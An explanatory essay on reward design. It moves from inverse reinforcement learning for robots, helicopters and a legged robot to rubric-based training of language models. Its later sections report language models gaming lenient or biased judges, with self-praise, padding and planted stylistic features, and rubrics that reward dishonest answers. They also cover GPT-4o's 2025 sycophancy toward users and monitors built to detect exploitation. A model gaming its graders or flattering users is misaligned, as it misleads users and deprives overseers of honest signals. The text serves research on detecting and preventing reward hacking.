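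Step 3 resembles the feasibility test from the diagnosis section, but here finding that no weights work is a good result, because it means that whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one of the learned policies does about as well as the expert. The designer can look through the policies and pick one, or the agent can choose among them at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals as close as possible to the expert's.

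The guarantee follows from the form of the reward. Let μ(π) be the list of average totals for policy π and w* the expert's true weights. The average return is w* · μ(π), so the difference between the agent's return and the expert's is

w* · μ(π) − w* · μ(expert) = w* · (μ(π) − μ(expert))

If the totals match, the returns are equal for any w*. If the two lists are within a distance ε of each other and w* has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to find the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that it may not find them. If the true reward also depends on something outside the list of terms, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the size of that missing part.

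### Demonstrating B to the coffee robot

Suppose the engineer demonstrates B, with a speed of 4 and four spills, and the robot starts with C, staying parked. It can also do A, or a new behavior, D, in which it stays parked and tips eight cups onto the floor.

| Round | Weight on speed | Weight on spills | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | A |
| 2 | −0.62 | 0.78 | D |
| 3 | None puts B ahead | None puts B ahead | Stop |

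In round 1, the engineer is faster than a parked robot and also spills more, so the weights reward both speed and spills. In round 2, B scores higher than both A and C only if the weights penalise speed and reward spills. By round 3, the robot can match the engineer's averages exactly by doing A on 40% of runs, C on 50% and D on 10%.

This mixture earns the same return as the engineer under any weighted sum of speed and spills, as the theorem guarantees. But it spills eight cups on half its runs and never drives like the engineer. Fixing the signs of the weights would not help, because the algorithm would then stop with A and C.

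The demonstrations supplied new weights, but the terms were still inadequate. The problem is solved by adding the term from the section on constraints, which is 1 for any run with more than four spills. The engineer's average on that term is 0, which rules out A and D. The robot can then reach an average speed of 4 only by doing B every time.

### Driving styles from two minutes of data

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where a few regions gave a reward. The method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's actions needed far more, because it had to learn the right action in each of 16,384 cells, which is much harder than learning a few weights.

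The researchers then used a highway simulator in which the car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. The terms recorded the car's lane, whether it was off the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One researcher demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Driver | Time in collision | Middle lane | Right lane |
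|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Human | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| | Learned | 0.01% | 23% | 60% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | Human | 12% | 47% | 47% |
| | Learned | 13% | 32% | 58% |

The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful driving style and 0.23 for the aggressive one, which makes sense. But it was also slightly positive for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. That driver hit cars without trying to, so the learned weights don't reliably show what the demonstrator wanted.

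### Choosing among rewards that fit

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, all policies tie for best, so the demonstrated one is optimal too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's average totals and otherwise favours nothing. "Maximum entropy" means as spread out as those totals allow. When actions have predictable results, the distribution has the form

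P(ζ) = e^(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) is its list of term totals and θ is the list of weights. Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators for all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used for comparisons.

To fit the weights, a program repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to

the expert's average total − the average total the model predicts

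If the expert spills less than the model predicts, the weight on spills falls. The adjustments stop when the expert's and the model's totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies too.

For the coffee robot with behaviours A to D, the fitted weights are 0.14 on speed and −0.20 on spills. Both have the right sign, which is an improvement on round 2 above. But the model does A on 29% of runs, B on 28%, C on 36% and D on 7%, even though the engineer did B every time. An ordinary agent trained to maximise this reward would choose C and stay parked, because the spill penalty is about 1.45 times the weight on speed, and C earns the most reward whenever that ratio is above 1.25.

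The method works better when the terms capture most of what matters. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The terms counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. The researchers then predicted the route of each new trip from its start and end, and measured how much of the prediction matched the driver's route.

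| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Earlier method, largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over choosing the fastest route is modest, but the test covered 7,403 trips. Ziebart and colleagues note that the largest-margin approach has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens when people behave imperfectly.

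### What pilots taught the Stanford helicopter

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford (2006) used demonstrations to teach a remote-controlled helicopter aerobatics. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* describes a reward with 24 terms, including squared errors in position and orientation and squared changes in the controls. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran apprenticeship learning to find the weights.

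The weights that the algorithm produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the final policies taken together, so any single policy may be terrible, and testing a terrible one can destroy a helicopter. The team still compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, but set the weights by hand. They looked for the terms on which the two differed most and raised or lowered those weights. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, unlike in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

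This is still the tuning loop, but the engineers had the pilot's flight to compare with and needed only a few rounds. In one manoeuvre, a tilted circle flown with the tail pointing inward, the helicopter held its position to within about 1.5 metres over 12 circuits, while expert pilots could keep that up for one or two.

The team had still been specifying the path of each manoeuvre by hand, and the reward penalised departures from it. They next estimated the path from demonstrations instead. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes collecting about ten demonstrations of a manoeuvre, keeping the best five or so and estimating the path the pilot had been trying to fly. Averaging the demonstrations doesn't work, because the pilot flies at a different pace each time and the average may be physically impossible. The algorithm treats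 each demonstration as a distorted copy of one hidden path, stretched or compressed in time. It alternates between lining up the demonstrations and estimating the path, using a model of how the helicopter moves. The engineers can also add advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place.

With the learned path, a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well. The team thinks this is because the helicopter could fly that path, whereas it often couldn't fly paths written by hand. One manoeuvre, the tic-toc, swings the helicopter back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-written paths for it failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the learned one on the first attempt. During rolls, the spread in position fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3.

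The new system also had a more accurate model of the helicopter's motion, so the learned path may not account for all of the improvement. Still, when the helicopter physically can't reach its target, new weights only change which errors it makes.

### A robot that moves like a dog

Legged robots often need a long list of penalties to stop them from moving in violent or unnatural ways. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced such a list with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. The clips showed the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, and software converted these motions to the proportions of the A1, a four-legged robot.

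The hand-written reward used for comparison had 13 style terms. It penalised bouncing, tilting, high motor forces, sudden changes in action, body collisions, hard footfalls and joints near their limits, among other things, and rewarded long steps. The scales on these terms ranged from 10 down to 0.00000025.

In their method, a neural network called a discriminator looks at two consecutive states and gives a score D. It learns to give 1 to motion from the dog and −1 to motion from the robot. The robot's style reward is

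max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when the motion looks exactly like the dog's, 0.75 when the discriminator's output D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The total reward is 0.35 times a task reward for following speed commands plus 0.65 times the style reward. The discriminator keeps learning as the robot improves, so the robot has to remove each difference from the dog's motion that the discriminator can detect.

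Apprenticeship learning has a similar structure. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes its reward weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, with each new policy optimized to be classified as the expert. The discriminator makes this separation without a list of reward terms, but the designer still decides which measurements it receives.

Escontrela and colleagues measured the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed.

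| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, dog style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Actual speed, 13 terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost, dog style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost, 13 terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The robot trained only on the task followed most commands very accurately, but it did so by vibrating its feet against the ground too violently to try on a real machine. The robot trained with the dog style used 21% to 32% less energy for the same weight and distance than the one trained with the 13 reward terms, but it ran slightly slower than commanded.

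The robot also learned to change gait, although nobody had written a reward for switching. It paced at low speeds, moving the legs on each side together. When the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second, it switched to a canter, in which all four feet briefly left the ground. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to dogs having evolved economical gaits over millions of years. That is plausible, but they compared the dog data with only one hand-written reward, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

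### Recordings that mislead or don't exist

Every method here depends on assumptions about the demonstrator. The maximum-entropy formula treats departures from the best behaviour as random, with large mistakes less likely than small ones. Systematic habits violate this assumption. If the engineer drives the coffee robot slowly because the remote control lags, the program will learn that slow driving is good, and more recordings of the same kind will make the error more consistent.

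Some tasks have no suitable demonstrator. A dog's gait transfers to a robot dog because their bodies are similar, but no animal moves like Sony's robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs. Sometimes a demonstration of a simpler task is enough. The Stanford team used demonstrations of ordinary flips to teach a helicopter a manoeuvre called chaos, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. They designed a controller to handle the spin separately. When people can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, as with the robot backflip, comparisons are a better source for the objective than demonstrations.

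It is also hard for a learner to surpass the expert it copies, since matching the expert's totals gives only the expert's return. Combining several imperfect demonstrations can help, because their mistakes differ. In Coates, Abbeel and Ng's *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, a helicopter trained this way outperformed its pilot's demonstrations in every case, and the pilot later agreed that it flew better than he had.

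The demonstrator can also rank the recordings. If the engineer ranks a run with four spills above one with six, and that above one with eight, a program can fit a reward to the order, as it would with other comparisons. That reward may score a run with two spills higher still, but it may also be wrong about such runs, since nobody demonstrated one.

A designer can also add a task reward so that the agent can go beyond the recordings. Escontrela and colleagues did this, and their robot followed commands for speeds and sharp turns that were not in the dog clips. The designer then has to choose a weight again, this time for style relative to the task. If the weight on style is too low, the robot may vibrate its feet again, and if it is too high, the robot may ignore commands. Even so, balancing two rewards is much less work than balancing 13 style terms and a task.

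### A written reward as a demonstration

When no one can demonstrate a task, a designer's hand-written reward can play a similar role. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, on which He and Dragan built their search tool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R)

R is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the written one. One approximation is to train an agent on the written reward, treat its behaviour as expert demonstrations and run inverse reinforcement learning on them. In this approximation, a larger β corresponds to more demonstrations.

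Suppose the delivery robot's training building had no wet floors, so the engineer never thought about them. Weights of −5, 0 and 5 on crossing a wet patch would all have produced the same behaviour there, so all three remain possible. In a new building, a short route crosses one patch and earns 22 points plus that weight, while a dry route earns 20. A robot that takes the written reward literally uses a weight of 0 and crosses the patch. A cautious robot compares the routes' worst cases, 17 and 20, and takes the dry route.

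Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. Robots that planned cautiously with the inferred rewards entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw measurements. The method did worse, though, when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known types.

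The same caution makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the original version considered only weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true rewards and the written ones can come from different sets, as long as a program can do the inference, so in principle the set of possible rewards can be broader than what the designer can write.

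### Writing one reward for each environment

When designers tune a single reward for several environments, fixing the behavior in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each reward as evidence about a common true reward. It multiplies the probabilities from the formula above and plans with the average reward under the resulting distribution.

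In two online studies, participants set reward weights with sliders. In one, 30 people tuned rewards for five grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each participant used both methods and tried to reproduce a trajectory shown on the screen. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time, and participants rated it 85% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the shortfall in true return on new environments, by 70%.

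Some of that improvement could have come from the inference instead of the separate rewards. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to rewards that participants had tuned for all the environments at once. That helped on the grid maps, but separate rewards still did better in both studies.

In follow-up studies with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of them. When every map contained all five, participants had to balance all of them each time, and the two methods performed about the same. The time saved was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Rewards took longer to tune on maps where few rewards worked, but these maps led to lower regret because a reward that worked on them was more likely to be close to the true one.

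The target trajectories all came from a hidden weighted sum of the same terms, so some set of weights was guaranteed to work in every environment. Without that guarantee, the program would still produce an average reward, and the designer could mistake this compromise for a solution even if it failed in several environments.

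## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on a weighted rubric?

In mathematics or coding, a program can often check a language model's answer, so the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Good answers to different open-ended questions may have little in common, so developers increasingly use a separate rubric for each prompt (the user's question). A second language model, the judge, grades answers against the rubric. The reward is often a weighted sum of the scores on the rubric's criteria, which has the same weaknesses as a robot's reward and some new ones.

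### Grading one answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the kind of rubric that researchers were using to evaluate models into a training reward. One of its medical prompts describes a man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

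The rubric for this prompt has seven criteria. The judge decides yes or no on each, and the score is

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria.

Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, with a warning about overcorrection. Another recommends about 150 mEq, explaining only that rapid correction is risky.

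| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why only part of the dose comes first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of acidity) | 2 | Yes | No |
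| Doesn't give the full dose without a warning | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 11/23 = 0.48 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The answer with the harmful recommendation scores higher. It also scores higher, 0.55 to 0.49, with the standard weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, which were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Tuning the weights would help in this case, because raising the weight on the recommended dose from 5 to 7 puts the safe answer ahead, 12/25 to 11/25.

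### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The training algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The language model is the policy, and each answer is a trajectory whose return is its score. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments).
2. The judge grades each answer.
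3. A program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as comparing multiple answers to a single question. Only relative scores matter. If two of four answers recommend the full dose and the other two the safe dose, the original weights give the full-dose answers an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1. The scores differ by only 1 point in 23, but a 10-point difference would produce the same advantages.

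A single wrong decision by the judge can therefore reverse the direction of training. Suppose the engineer has raised the weight on the recommended dose to 7, so the safe answers have the positive advantage. The fourth criterion requires both the calculation and a note about the lower dose. If the judge credits the full-dose answers for the calculation alone, their score rises to 14/25 and the advantages switch signs. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports such reversals after judges credited empty assurances or generic safety advice in place of the required content.

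### Differences from a robot's reward

As with any weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, and a quality that no criterion mentions doesn't affect the score. A robot's collision term usually comes from a sensor or a simulator, but a rubric's terms depend on how a language model interprets each criterion. It might take "Mentions the risk of overcorrection" to require only a passing phrase, or a proper explanation.

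The criteria also change with every prompt. GPT-4o wrote about 155,000 criteria from reference answers for the roughly 20,000 prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset. Nobody can watch the model's behaviour on each prompt and tune that rubric's weights, so in practice people adjust a few weights for whole categories of criteria. The model doesn't normally see the rubric during training, so it can only learn habits that earn points under many rubrics, such as covering more topics or adding a disclaimer.

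Early results were good. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations graded with criteria written by doctors, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. That method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of adding up separate decisions. The weights seemed to matter little. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the simulated arm that pressed buttons, the choice of terms also mattered more than most of their weights.

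### When the judge is wrong

A rising score can hide two problems. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a poor rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to separate these problems.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

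On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields. The weak judge was mostly too lenient, especially in science, where it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited. They calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that went to criteria all three panel members said the answer did not meet.

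| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge wrongly accepted only about 10% of criteria before training, but by the end about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. As with learned reward models, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Repeating the medical experiment with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise.

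The wrong credit came with a loss of quality. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near there. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they gave no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error:

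- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required support.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic.

The judge was instructed to answer no if any part of a criterion was not met, but it still accepted partial matches. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a test in which 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Guessing would give 50%.

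The study also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how likely the same model would be to write them without it. In every run, that likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The untrained model was already good at following a rubric it could see, and the panel scored its answers to the medical prompts at 0.75. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38.

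### When the judge is right but the rubric is poor

The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the medical training run that used it still went wrong. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it.

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
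|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness but made everything else worse. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics left out. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% for avoiding something, such as a false statement. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6%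 for the second.

The size of the decline is less certain. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to look closely for false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These instructions probably increased the panel's preference for the original model. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, though correctness and conciseness still declined. The researchers also trained only one model per setup, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

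### Why new weights cannot add a criterion

Suppose a short answer to the bicarbonate question meets all seven criteria. A second answer repeats it and adds two pages about kidney disease, including a made-up drug interaction. No criterion covers padding or false claims about drugs, so both answers score 1 whatever the weights are.

If the short answer doesn't interpret the base deficit and the long answer does so somewhere in its extra pages, the long answer scores higher with any positive weights. The reward needs a new term, as it did for the delivery robot that passed people at full speed.

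If a rubric does have a criterion for false statements, giving it more weight might help. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by reweighting whole categories. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a test of a different weighting on medical rubrics with Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, and appropriateness, scored with separate doctor-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for this user.

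| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with a reweighted rubric | 32.0 | 25.3 |

This alternative set of weights made no useful difference, though another set might. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the ordinary weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

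The researchers could see this incentive before training by editing answers to 300 medical cases and scoring the results. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it. Knox and colleagues used the same kind of check on driving rewards when they compared a crash with staying parked.

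The researchers attribute the loss of appropriateness more to adding up separate criteria than to missing criteria, because grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss. Missing criteria could still explain some of the other two-thirds.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many hidden preferences at once, so it's hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier by adding one known preference at a time:

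reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected the chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, self-praise, a fixed format, and a warm tone with phrases like blessings. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

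| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. All three instruction models that exploited a bonus ended up below 31.7, but on health questions only the self-praising model fell below 42.8.

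The model began exploiting features earlier when they tended to appear in good answers at the start of training. Wang and colleagues think this is because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the model began exploiting it late. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, but a trial run of 400 steps would have missed self-praise, which did the most damage on both benchmarks.

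A real judge's biases may be weaker than a bonus worth half a perfect score, but the model found the features in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. Such a bias acts like a reward term that isn't in the rubric, so the designer has no weight to turn down and first has to notice the bias. The researchers built a language model agent that looks for signs of exploitation in training logs. Its best version wasn't told about the bonus, but it estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read sampled answers one step at a time missed three of the six cases.

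A better judge has limits here too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a project in which judges that reasoned before grading were harder to exploit, but the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when language models write the rubrics. They collected 169 tasks in which a question demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer says that the support is missing. Each task comes with a list of claims that an honest answer may make and claims that it may not. The rubric writer doesn't see this list.

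The test has four stages:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against the list of permitted claims.

A weighted rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents give no such probability and report no trials on preventing infection. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100 and the honest one 36. Because the dishonest answer earned full marks on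 every criterion, no positive weights could put the honest answer ahead.

On a set of 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of rubrics failed, depending on which of 11 writers produced them. On 45 harder tasks, which Qin and colleagues chose because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the rubric failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on these 45 tasks, so sound rubrics were possible.

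An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for the best rubric writer and from 67% to 49% for a weaker one.

These figures don't show how often training would go wrong. The attacking model could read the rubric, while a model in training normally has to discover what scores well by trial and error. The rates also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model. Qin and colleagues did not test whether the ranking of rubric writers would stay the same with a different checker.

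### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward signal can also upset the balance among the existing ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

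A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

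This can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose that signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of w on user ratings, the frank answer's total is 0.8 + 0.6w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer has the higher total when w is above two-thirds.

OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the user ratings may not have been the only cause. In the invented example, lowering w would fix the problem, but someone has to notice it first, and OpenAI's tests before launch didn't measure sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

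## Which changes to a rubric work when new weights do not?

Suppose a rubric for factual questions scores answers on whether they are correct and whether they cite a source. A citation lets the reader check the claim when the answer is correct, but makes the mistake more convincing when it is wrong. The designer therefore ranks the four kinds of answer in the order below, where a is the weight on correctness and b is the weight on citing.

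| Answer, best first | Weighted sum | With a gate | With a gate and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cited | a + b | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, uncited | a | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, uncited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, cited | b | 0 | −0.5 |

The first answer beats the second only if b is positive, and the third beats the fourth only if b is negative, so no choice of weights produces both rankings.

A gate counts the citation only if the answer is correct:

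reward = correct + 0.5 × correct × cited

This removes the contradiction, but the two wrong answers now tie. The tie matters because a model can be uncertain about its answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, adding a citation earns 0.5p on average. That is never negative, so the reward gives no incentive to leave a citation out.

Adding a rule that subtracts d points when an answer is both wrong and cited breaks the tie. Citing then changes the score by 0.5p − d(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above d/(0.5 + d). With d = 0.5, as in the last column, citing raises the average score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With d = 4.5, the threshold is 90%. The designer again has a weight to tune, but this one sets how confident the model must be for citing to raise its average score.

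*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices. Weights rescale each criterion's contribution. Aggregation determines how the scores combine, and this is the part a gate changes.

### Rewarding short answers only if they are correct

In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA tested gating on a problem where suitable weights seemed to exist. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) earned w points. Any w between 0 and 1 ranks a correct long answer above a wrong short one.

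Training still favoured length, which was easier to learn. In a run with a smaller model, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The researchers tried four values of w, then repeated the runs with a gate that gave the length bonus only to correct answers. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with GRPO as the training algorithm:

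| Length weight w | Accuracy, no gate | Too long, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Too long, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |

Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its answers. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of long answers without the gate, but each reduction in w had a clear effect when the gate was used.

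The evidence for gating is mixed under GRPO. At w = 1, the gated run only matched the accuracy of the best ungated run and produced about six times as many long answers. Gating did better with the researchers' own algorithm, GDPO. The gated model scored 57.7% with 12.3% of answers too long, while the most accurate ungated model scored 54.7% with 3.9% too long. Across five benchmarks, the gated model averaged 70.4% and the ungated one 69.3%.

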